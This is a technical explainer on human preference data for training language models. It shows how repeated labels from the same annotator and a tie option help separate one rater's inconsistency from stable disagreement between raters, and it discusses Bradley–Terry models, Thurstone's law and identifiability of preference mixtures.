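# Telling apart within-rater inconsistency and between-rater disagreement in human preference data

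## Why two labels on the same pair can conflict

Companies that build chatbots pay annotators (also called raters or labellers) to read a prompt and two responses, then mark the response they prefer. Thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset, which developers use to train language models to produce more of what people like. The choices often conflict. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain annotation error.

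Two labels on the same pair can conflict because the annotators have different, stable preferences, which is between-rater disagreement. They can also conflict because of within-rater inconsistency, where one person would label the same pair differently on different occasions, so even two people with identical tastes can give opposite labels. A developer who mistakes disagreement for inconsistency will average away a real minority's preferences, while the opposite mistake may lead them to tailor models to groups that do not exist.

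### From a label to a trained model

Preference labels are used in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one early interface in which an annotator talks with a model, gets two candidate answers and picks one on a graded scale. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, but some early work used eight points, which leaves no middle option. Developers commonly reduce each rating to a binary signal, A or B, before training, so most of the grading is lost.

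Training then has two stages, which Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) set out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. In the first, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices they need a theory of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

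P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the probability of choosing A depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If a pair has many labels, its training loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of labels that favor A. If 60 of 100 labels favor A, training therefore moves the gap towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

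The second stage fine-tunes the language model to write responses that earn a high reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, since training on reward alone can make the model lose what it learned earlier. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, merges the two stages. It defines the reward of a response as β × (log of its probability under the model in training − log of its probability under the original model), where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. It then puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the labels, with no separate reward model.

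Both routes assume that the probability of choosing a response doesn't depend on who is choosing, since the formula has terms for response A and response B but none for the person. Dumoulin and colleagues show that a reward model trained this way recovers the preferences of a single annotator, provided that annotator chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. They also warn that the approach could have trouble with a population whose viewpoints differ. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same assumption built into the format of many alignment datasets.

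### What can lie behind a conflict

In an example Xu and colleagues take from MultiPref, a user asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response starts directly with the first recipe, while the other opens with a cheerful line about how fun blue cocktails are and then lists its five. One annotator preferred the first response and another preferred the second. Xu and colleagues plausibly read the split as a difference in stylistic taste, but at least five different causes could have produced the same two labels.

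The conflict may be momentary noise, which occurs when annotators find the two responses so nearly equal that they could choose differently a moment later, even though nothing about them or their circumstances has changed. It may also come from a state, which is a temporary condition such as tiredness, a mood or a consideration that happens to be on the annotator's mind. For example, someone near the end of a long shift may want only the recipes, but enjoy the friendly opening the next morning.

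In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw on measurement theory from psychology to split labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and situational factors such as fatigue, distraction, hunger or a noisy room. In their true-or-false examples, two annotators with different medical knowledge give opposite answers to a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and both repeat their answers on a second trial. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth, one annotator answers "true" the first time and "false" the second. For preference data, it helps to divide the situational part further, separating states that last a while from variation between one moment and the next. Tiredness affects both labels that a tired annotator gives five minutes apart, so the two may agree and still differ from what that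 person would choose next week.

A third cause is a stable difference in values or taste, which is the cause Xu and colleagues have in mind. For example, one person prefers warm answers and another prefers brief ones, and both will still have the same preference a month later.

Ambiguous instructions are a fourth cause of conflict, and are easy to confuse with differences in taste. If the instructions say only "choose the more helpful response", one annotator may take "helpful" to mean quick to use and another may take it to include a pleasant tone. Each will apply that reading consistently, so the conflict is as stable as a conflict of taste. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects. They use "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions give too little information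 to settle the label, and "subjectivity" for cases where the label depends on the annotator's own values and beliefs. Clearer instructions can end a conflict over what "helpful" means, but they can only suppress a conflict of taste, by telling annotators whose taste to apply.

The last cause is a tie that the interface does not allow. An annotator who values both responses equally, or who cannot compare them at all, still has to choose one. Xu and colleagues insist that such indifference is not disagreement, since annotators who would all have chosen "tie" agree with each other. How the forced choice appears in the data depends on how annotators make it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) models it as a fair coin toss, so the same annotator may choose differently the second time, which resembles momentary noise. Real annotators may instead break ties by habit,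 such as always choosing the response on the left or the shorter one, which makes the tie look like a stable preference.

Noise and shifting states make a rater inconsistent, while different values and interpretations of the instructions make raters disagree with each other. When raters must choose between responses they consider tied, their labels can look like either inconsistency or disagreement. Several of these causes can affect the same pair at once.

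### Two worlds with the same labels

Let p be the probability that a given annotator picks the first response of a given pair, so p can differ between annotators and between pairs. An annotator with p = 1 always picks the first response, one with p = 0 never does, and one with p = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either.

Suppose two hypothetical populations of annotators look at the same pair. In world A, every annotator has p = 0.6, so each leans slightly towards the first response but sometimes picks the second. In world B, 60% of annotators have p = 1 and always pick the first response, while the other 40% have p = 0 and always pick the second.

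Suppose a developer draws 1,000 annotators at random and asks each of them once which of two responses they prefer. In world A, every annotator picks the first response with probability 0.6. In world B, 60% of annotators always pick the first response and 40% never do, so a randomly drawn annotator again picks it with probability 0.6. Both worlds give about 600 votes to 400, with a standard deviation of about 15 votes between samples. In both, two annotators drawn at random contradict each other 48% of the time. Many mixtures in between give the same results. For example, if half the population picked the first response with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the expected split would still be 60 to 40.

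A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels would give the same reward gap of 0.41 in both worlds. That gap is a fair description of every annotator in world A but of none in world B. A chatbot that always gives the first response would suit everyone in world A a little better than one that always gives the second, but in world B it would give 40% of people the response they never choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a second label from the same annotators distinguishes the two worlds.

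### Thurstone's one observer and many

The distinction is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to place things such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting on a scale using nothing but comparisons between two at a time. He began with the inconsistency of one person, who gives different judgments of the same pair on successive occasions. From this he concluded that the impression an object makes is not fixed but fluctuates around a most common value. His law reads:

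S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two objects on the scale. x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments in favour of the first object, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve (60% becomes 0.25). The two σs measure how widely each impression fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. Thurstone explained r by what is in effect a state in the sense used above. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples of handwriting, so the two impressions rise together. A mood therefore reverses a comparison only if it raises one impression more than the other.

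Thurstone then distinguished five cases, and the first two correspond to the two kinds of data here. Case I covers repeated judgments by a single observer. He wrote a year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, that the law applies ideally when that observer makes several hundred judgments of every pair. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each observer judges each pair only once. Thurstone saw that this required the extra assumption that impressions follow a normal curve across people as well as within one person. He thought the assumption was probably safe for lifted weights but "not so certain" for handwriting or English composition, and chatbot answers are much more like English composition than weights. For practical purposes he still accepted it for handwriting and composition, so long as the observers were not "split in some curious way" by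 liking or disliking certain features of a sample, as they are in World B.

### What preference datasets record

Whether anyone can separate the causes of a conflict afterwards depends on how many labels the dataset has for each pair, whether an identifier links labels from the same annotator, and whether there are any repeats, meaning second labels on the same pair by the same annotator. Data without these identifiers are anonymous for this purpose, even if the developer knows who worked on the project.

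Much of the evidence is not public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. According to Xu and colleagues, the major early public datasets have a single annotator per example or merge several labels into one. Anthropic's HH dataset from 2022 is typical. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no breakdown of the labels by person.

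For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 examples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required three to five independent annotators to rate each pair on a six-step scale without a tie. They kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the example if even those lay more than two points apart. They reasoned that such a spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important, but the filter doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also raises the measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and credit the filtering for part of it.

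The averaging can turn a mild disagreement into a tie. If two annotators find the first response slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the mean rounds to zero. The field description in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* catalogue entry describes zero as "about the same", although no annotator had that option. The release includes the individual scores, each with a sentence or two of reasons, but the sample records show no annotator identifier. A reader can therefore see that three people differed on one pair but can't track any one annotator across pairs.

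Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset goes furthest towards showing who differs from whom. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, and 2,582 of the prompts have labels from at least ten people. But Zhang and colleagues do not list having the same annotator label the same pair twice among the dataset's design features.

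On Arena, a public voting site, visitors write their own prompt, read replies from two models and vote. They can choose "tie" or "both bad", so they don't have to pick a winner. But according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page, which covers 128,287 of these votes, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Arena (2025) numbers the votes within a session, which puts one visitor's choices in order, but the site draws a new pair of models after every vote, so the next choice concerns different responses.

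Repeats are the scarcest of the three, and not only in preference data. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported checking annotators against their own earlier labels. Few of the people they interviewed had done this. One said, "I don't know that that's ever been done," and another called it low-hanging fruit.

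## What one label per person can and cannot show

Because repeated labels are so scarce, most preference datasets have at most one label per annotator on any pair. Saravanan and colleagues showed that when such labels are also anonymous, a developer learns only one number for each pair, the share of votes for the first response. The developer can't tell from that share whether people disagree with each other, waver or have no preference. They also worked out what a developer gains by asking the same person twice and by letting annotators decline to choose.

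### A model with hidden ties

In the model, every annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects their choice, such as values, taste, or how they read the instructions. For a given pair, an annotator may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no strict preference. The type sets the probability of each reaction, so the same person can react differently on another occasion. If the interface has no tie button, an annotator without a preference picks either response with equal probability.

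Suppose someone would prefer the first response 50% of the time, the second 20% and neither 30%. Their lean, written m, is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. When they have to choose, a coin flip settles each tie, so they pick the first response in half of the tied cases as well, with total probability p = 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. In general, p = (1 + m)/2.

Three quantities then describe how a whole population sees one pair:

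- **Average direction (μ)** is the mean of m across annotators. It runs from −1, where everyone always prefers the second response, to 1, where everyone always prefers the first.
- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if they all have the same lean, and 1 if half always prefer one response and half always prefer the other.
- **Hidden ties (α)** is the average chance of having no strict preference.

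Because m = 2p − 1, differences between people are twice as large in m as in p. The variance is therefore four times as large, so τ = 4Var(p).

### Three worlds behind an even split

Single forced choices reveal μ, since the expected share of votes for the first response is (1 + μ)/2. They don't reveal τ or α. Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with three populations that all split 50–50, so that μ = 0 in each:

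| World | How annotators react to the pair | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Everyone has a passing preference, equally often for either response | 0 | 0 |
| Split | Half always prefer the first response, half always prefer the second | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | Nobody ever has a preference | 0 | 1 |

A developer would want to know which of these worlds they are in. In the split world, two audiences want different chatbots. In the tie world, nobody minds which response they get, or perhaps nobody can compare the two.

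The theorem gives the full range of possibilities. For a given μ, the combinations of α and τ that fit the votes are exactly those that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because only people with a preference can tilt the vote, so there must be enough of them to produce the observed lean. The limit on τ holds because variance is the mean of m² minus μ², and the mean of m² can't exceed 1 − α, the average chance of having a preference. To show that every combination inside these limits can occur, Saravanan and colleagues build a population for each one by mixing annotators who are all identical with annotators who each give the same reaction every time.

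For the 60–40 split of worlds A and B, μ is 0.2. If there are no ties, τ can be anywhere from 0 (world A) to 0.96 (world B). Ties can make up as much as 80% of reactions. In that case, 80% of annotators might have no preference and choose by coin toss, while the other 20% always prefer the first response. The second response would still get 40 votes in 100, although nobody prefers it. The ambiguity disappears only when the vote is unanimous.

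*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the preference information in a set of comparisons consists of these choice shares, one for each prompt and pair of responses. If no set of rewards can match all the shares, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

### Why more of the same labels do not help

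Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test can reliably tell world A from world B using anonymous forced choices, however large the dataset. Any given set of labels has the same probability in both worlds, so a rule that returns either "world A" or "world B" will return "world B" equally often in both. If it raises a false alarm in world A 5% of the time, it also detects world B only 5% of the time and misses it 95% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

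The same holds for decisions. If one action is right in world A and another is right in world B, any procedure that relies on these labels will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

Anonymous labels on other pairs don't make the test work either, because the model doesn't restrict how a person's preferences on different pairs are related. Methods that do assume a relation, for example that the population consists of a few groups with consistent tastes, can extract more from pooled comparisons, but their conclusions then depend on that assumption. The alternative is to ask raters a different question. Saravanan and colleagues consider two options, which are to repeat the same forced choice with the same person or to offer a choice that lets the person avoid choosing.

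### What a second label from the same person adds

Ask one annotator with choice probability p about the same pair twice, and suppose the two answers are independent draws. They contradict themselves by picking the first response and then the second, with probability p(1 − p), or by doing the reverse, with the same probability. The total is 2p(1 − p), or 2p − 2p². Averaging over annotators, with E standing for the average, gives the rate at which people contradict themselves:

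D_same = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]

Now draw two different annotators, with choice probabilities p and p′. They contradict each other with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p), or p + p′ − 2pp′. Since the two people are independent draws from the same population, the average of pp′ is simply the average of p multiplied by itself:

D_diff = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])²

Subtracting one from the other removes the common term and leaves

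D_diff − D_same = 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²) = 2Var(p)

because the expression in brackets is the variance of p. Saravanan and colleagues write the same gap as τ/2, which agrees with τ = 4Var(p). In words, the extent to which two people contradict each other more often than one person contradicts himself is twice the variance of their stable tendencies.

World C is the mixture in which half the annotators have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.3. Annotators in the 0.9 half contradict themselves 18% of the time and those in the 0.3 half 42% of the time, which averages to 30%. The three worlds compare as follows:

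| World | Choice probabilities | D_diff | D_same | Gap | Var(p) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60% have 1, 40% have 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| C | Half 0.9, half 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

D_diff is the same in every row because single labels determine it, so all the new information is in D_same. World C would be easy to misread without D_same. Its two groups lean in opposite directions, but a good part of the disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

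One repeat per annotator still isn't enough to determine the number or size of the groups. In a fourth population, 36% of annotators always pick the first response and the other 64% pick it with probability 0.375. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, as in world C, so the two populations produce identical repeat data. But nearly two thirds of this population leans towards the second response, compared with half of world C. Telling them apart would take a third label from each person.

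### What a tie button adds

Annotators contradict themselves half the time in both the coin world and the tie world, so repeating a forced choice can't distinguish the two. A "no preference" button can, because everybody presses it in the tie world and nobody does in the coin world. The share of annotators who press it is α, and μ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second. Nobody presses the button in the split world either, so it can't distinguish that world from the coin world. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeats and a tie option.

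World A is ambiguous in the same way. Every annotator might prefer the first response on 60% of occasions and the second on the other 40%, or every annotator might have no preference on 80% of occasions and prefer the first response on the remaining 20%. If annotators choose at random when they have no preference, forced choices look the same in both cases however often the developer repeats them, even though no one ever prefers the second response in the latter case.

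All this assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either response, which Saravanan and colleagues chose as the most favourable case for forced choice. Suppose instead that 40% of annotators prefer the first response, 40% prefer the second, and the 20% without a preference always click on the first. The first response then wins 60–40, although the annotators with a preference are evenly divided. A developer who doesn't know about this habit can no longer use single labels to identify even the direction of the average preference.

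Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order doesn't expose a rater's habit of choosing by position or length, because the habit looks like a stable preference. Showing the responses in a fresh random order each time makes labels based on position nearly random, but it doesn't remove a habit of choosing the shorter response.

A single abstain button also combines people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them at all. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons reveal the share of each. They also consider asking the same person twice with the button available both times, which shows whether abstaining is a stable trait and whether people who often abstain tend to lean one way when they do choose.

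### From estimates to a decision

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule with two cut-offs, one for ties and one for persistent disagreement:

- If α is above its cut-off, query: collect richer feedback on the pair, or abstain from deciding.
- If α is at or below its cut-off and τ is above its own, personalize.
- If neither is above its cut-off, denoise, which means treating the conflict as noise around a shared preference.

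They check for ties first because a pair on which many people have no preference is a poor basis for either of the other actions.

A high τ alone does not justify personalization. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ cannot distinguish a difference in values from a lasting difference in how people interpret the task, such as two readings of "helpful". A developer would have to find out which difference is present before building different models for different users.

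A simulation tested the rule on simulated annotators and 360 pairs, 120 for each action, with both cut-offs set at 0.15. Pairs that called for denoising had τ = 0.02 and α = 0.02. Pairs that called for personalization had τ = 0.35 instead, and pairs that called for a query had α = 0.35. All three groups had the same set of expected vote shares, so single labels could not show which action was right. Each pair received 512 single labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeats and an equal number of labels with a tie option.

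With only single labels, the simulated developer denoised every pair and was right for a third of them. With repeats added, the developer could identify the pairs that needed personalization but mistook ties for noise. With only the tie option added, the developer could identify ties but could not separate disagreement from noise. The developer reliably recovered all three actions only with both repeats and the tie option.

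The simulated annotators are built to obey the model's assumptions, so the test confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real people. Saravanan and colleagues don't present it as a benchmark. The test also shows how noisy the estimates are. By the paper's variance formulas, an estimate of τ from 64 repeats on one pair has a standard error of about 0.12. The pairs that needed denoising were 0.13 below the cut-off, so the estimate would fall above it for roughly 15% of them.

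### How many repeats it takes

The paper also gives sample sizes that are sure to be enough. Let the margin Γ be the smallest distance between the true values of τ and α and their cut-offs, let Q be the number of pairs, and let δ be the accepted chance of choosing a wrong action for any of them. It is then sufficient to collect, for every pair,

repeats ≥ (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

single labels ≥ (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

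labels with a tie option ≥ (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

For one pair, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is ln(120), or about 4.79. The developer would need about 15,000 annotators who label the pair twice, 61,000 single labels and 960 labels with a tie option. This is an impractical amount of labour for a single pair of chatbot answers, even though the target is demanding, since a margin of 0.1 in τ corresponds to a change of only 5 percentage points in the gap between D_diff and D_same.

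The bounds are very loose. They require each estimate's error to be at most half the margin, although any error smaller than the full margin leaves the estimate on the correct side of the cut-off. Halving the allowed error quadruples the required sample. The bounds also use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any data within a fixed range and doesn't account for how much the labels actually vary. A rough calculation using the normal distribution and the paper's variance formulas suggests that fewer than 800 repeats and 800 single labels would put the estimate of τ within 0.1 of the true value 95% of the time.

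Even 800 repeats on one pair is far more than any developer is likely to collect, so it is more practical to pool over pairs. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 pairs and shows each to two annotators, one of whom labels it twice. Those 3,000 labels give one comparison between people and one within a person for every pair. The average gap between the two disagreement rates estimates the average of 2Var(p), with a standard error of about 0.02. If all the pairs resembled world C, where the gap is 0.18, that error would easily be small enough to show that some disagreement is stable.

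The pooled average doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across pairs. An average gap of 0.18 could mean that every pair resembles world C, or that three pairs in eight resemble world B, with a firm split, while the rest resemble world A. Applying the three-action rule requires an answer for each pair, and getting one from a handful of labels requires a model of what the pairs have in common.

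Chew and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models, which use all the items at once to estimate how much of the variation comes from the items, the annotators and the labelling occasions. Their data came from VariErr, in which four annotators labelled 500 items by judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two months later assessed the pooled labels and explanations. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the variance between items was close to zero and the variance between annotators was 1.41. Four is a small number of people from which to estimate how much people differ, but the reversal shows that the diagnosis depends heavily on what counts as an error.

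These models can easily detect an annotator who is strict on every item, but in preference data a general tendency to choose the first response means little when the order is arbitrary. Differences of taste appear in how a particular annotator reacts to a particular pair. With one label per annotator and pair, the model cannot separate that reaction from noise unless it also includes features of the responses, such as their length. Chew and colleagues similarly warn that the components can be confounded when there are few annotators or repeats.

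### When repeats mislead

One assumption behind the repeat identity is that an annotator's type stays the same between the two labels and includes nothing temporary. A temporary state that lasts through a session violates this because it looks like a stable preference. A lasting change of mind causes the opposite error. If one in ten annotators in world B switched sides between the two labels and the overall split stayed at 60–40, D_same would rise from 0 to 0.10, which would look like some wavering even though everyone held a firm view both times.

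The other assumption is that the two answers are independent once the type is fixed. This could fail, most obviously if people remember their first answer. Survey researchers face the same problem when they repeat a question to check its reliability. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) warn that people influenced by their earlier answers can appear more consistent than they are, which leads researchers to overestimate reliability.

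If 30% of annotators in world A remember their first answer and repeat it, D_same falls from 0.48 to about 0.34, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.29. That is well above the simulation's cut-off of 0.15, so following the rule would mean personalizing for a population in which everyone has the same tendencies.

How much people remember within one sitting is less certain. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, revisited the independence assumption because they found little evidence on the size of memory effects within a single survey. It is also unclear how memory effects in surveys carry over to preference labelling. An annotator who has read dozens of similar chatbot answers may quickly forget one pair but remember an odd or offensive response.

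People can also depart from independence in the other direction, by varying their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row after telling them that the questions would repeat. A large majority varied their answers in both conditions. When the repeats came in a row, 71% did so, according to their overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022). Forgetting can't easily explain that result, and some of these people may have wanted a mixture of the two options. An annotator who likes both responses might likewise vote once for each.

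Deliberate switching makes people look less stable than they are. If 10% of annotators in world A always reversed their first answer, D_same would be 0.53, higher than the 0.48 for two different people. The estimated variance would then be negative. A real variance can't be negative, so a clearly negative result is a sign that independence has failed. Independence can also fail when the result is positive, because memory and switching can partly cancel out. Waiting longer before the repeat should weaken both, but it also gives annotators more time to change their minds. Memory may also still matter after a long wait, since Rettig and Struminskaya thought it necessary to test what their respondents remembered four months after the first answer.

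## Finding groups of people in pooled comparisons

Because annotators rarely label the same pair twice, researchers have looked for groups of annotators in data without repeated labels. Anonymous labels on a single pair give only the share of votes for each response, which is not enough to identify groups. But when the same population compares several responses with one another, the vote shares on different pairs constrain each other. A developer who assumes a rule for how each person chooses can then use those shares to look for groups with different preferences.

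### The trace that two groups leave

Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the same prompt. Half of them like length and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for the three answers respectively. The other half don't care about length and pick at random. In the pooled comparisons, the medium answer beats the short one 69% of the time, and the long answer beats the medium one equally often.

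If everyone shared one set of rewards, a 69% share would mean a reward gap of 0.80. The gap between the long and short answers would be 1.60, and the long answer would win 83% of the time. In this population it wins only 74% of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry model can't have produced the votes.

A mixture of two Bradley–Terry models describes such a population:

P(i beats j) = w × aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) + (1 − w) × bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ)

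Here w is the first group's share, aᵢ is e raised to the reward that this group gives response i, and bᵢ is the corresponding score for the second group. Only the ratios between scores within each group matter, so we can set a₁ and b₁ to 1. With n responses, that leaves 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 scores in each group, plus w. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one equation.

| Responses | Unknowns | Equations |
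|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With four or fewer responses, there are more unknowns than equations, so the same votes fit many different pairs of groups. In the example above, the developer can tell that one set of rewards isn't enough, but not what the groups are. With five responses, there could be enough equations to identify the two groups. Counting unknowns and equations the same way for K groups gives a minimum of 2K + 1 responses.

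Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, because these equations aren't linear. Whether the solution is unique remained an open question until Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that the two-group mixture is generically identifiable with five or more responses. A model is identifiable at particular parameter values if no other values give the same probabilities, apart from those obtained by swapping the names of the two groups. It is generically identifiable if this holds everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of being in that set.

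Strict identifiability allows no exceptions, so it can be much harder to achieve than generic identifiability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the known limits for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. When each person ranks the same ten responses, a mixture of six or more groups is not strictly identifiable, but mixtures of up to 24 groups are generically identifiable.

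### How the proof works

Zhang and colleagues first multiply out the fractions to turn the equations into polynomials, then add equations that keep the denominators from being zero. The system always has at least two solutions, which are the true groups and the same groups with their names swapped. They then prove that, under a condition on the coefficients, the number of solutions in one example is the same in almost every other case. Their example has five responses, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one group and 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 in the other, and gives the first group a share of 0.3. They used the algebra program Magma to confirm that this example has exactly two solutions.

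The condition is there because an unlucky example could give the wrong count. The equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has one solution when t = 0 but two for every other t, since the second solution, 1/t, goes to infinity as t approaches 0. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compute a Gröbner basis, a standard form of the system, and check that none of its coefficients becomes zero in their example.

Cases with more responses follow by induction. The comparisons among the first n − 1 responses determine the group shares and scores, and the comparisons with the new response then give linear equations in its two unknown scores.

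The theorem requires exact vote shares on every pair, from a population that consists of two groups. A dataset with two responses per prompt gives only one equation per prompt. A leaderboard such as Arena comes closer if the chatbots are treated as the items, since many visitors compare the same chatbots. But visitors write their own prompts, so a "group" found there might be a kind of task, such as coding, that the same people set on some days and not others.

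### Opposed camps that cancel out

A simple example shows what the exceptions look like. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by a list of features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and each annotator by a list of weights β on those features. The reward is the weighted sum. Now let half the annotators have weights β and the other half −β, so that each camp likes exactly what the other dislikes. If g is the reward gap between two responses for the first camp and σ is the logistic function, then

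P(first response wins) = ½σ(g) + ½σ(−g) = ½

because σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g). Every comparison comes out 50–50 whatever β is, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

This is consistent with the theorem, since camps with exactly equal sizes and exactly opposite tastes belong to the set of measure zero. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example and suggest that practitioners may assume such cases don't arise. But when a population is close to such a case, its votes differ only slightly from what a single Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose 55% of annotators give the three answers rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and 45% have the opposite tastes. The neighbouring answers split 53.8 to 46.2. Given those splits, a single Bradley–Terry model predicts that the long answer beats the short one 57.6% of the time, but the true figure is 54.8%. By a rough normal approximation, a developer would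 need about 3,800 votes on each of the three pairs for that difference to reach two standard errors. With a 51–49 split, the developer would need more than 90,000 on each. Even then, the developer would have learned only that one set of rewards doesn't fit.

The number of groups matters even more. Suppose 60% of annotators share one taste, while the other 40% are split equally between two opposed camps. The camps cancel out, so the votes are the same as if 40% of annotators chose at random. A two-group model fits these votes perfectly, with 60% of annotators sharing a taste and 40% having no preference. The developer would conclude that the 40% don't care, when they actually have strong but opposing preferences. If the model allows any distribution of weights, this ambiguity affects nearly every population, because nearly every population could contain some opposed camps that cancel out.

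### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a simple remedy: show each annotator three responses and ask for the best. Suppose short, medium and long answers score −1, 0 and 1 for length, and half the annotators give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Each pair still splits 50–50. With all three answers shown, the group that likes length picks the long one 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the other group does the reverse. Overall, the medium answer gets 12% of votes and the other two get 44% each, whereas each would get a third if everyone chose at random.

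The reason lies in the shape of the choice formula. For two responses that differ by x on one feature, the vote share for small x is

½ + E[β]x/4 − E[β³]x³/48 + …

which contains only the odd moments of β (the averages of β, β³, β⁵ and so on). Opposed camps of equal size have odd moments of zero, so they disappear. The share of the medium answer, when the others lie at distance x on either side, is ⅓ − E[β²]x²/9 + …, which does depend on the spread of β.

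Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from economics, where researchers have long used the same model to study how consumers choose between products. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind determine the whole distribution of β, with no restriction on the number of groups. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem needs four conditions beyond the linear reward:

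- Each person chooses from at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary freely in some region around zero.
- An annotator's weights are independent of which responses the annotator sees.
- The moments of β are finite and don't grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions, among others.

Chatbot data can easily break the second and third conditions. A realistic list of text features is very long, and no dataset varies all of them freely. On a site where visitors write their own prompts, people who like code see more code. A developer can fix this by assigning prompts at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume.

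The model also fixes how one person reacts to a third option. Under the logit formula, the ratio between the chances of choosing any two responses stays the same whatever else is on offer. Fang and colleagues point to the standard objection, the "red bus–blue bus" problem. Suppose an annotator likes two recipes equally and the third response is a near copy of the second. The formula gives each of the three responses a third of the votes, but a real annotator might still choose the first recipe half the time and split the rest between the two copies. A model built on the formula can fit the first recipe's extra votes only if some people strongly prefer the first recipe and others the second, so it misreads a habit that everyone shares as a disagreement.

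### Sorting annotators with EM-DPO

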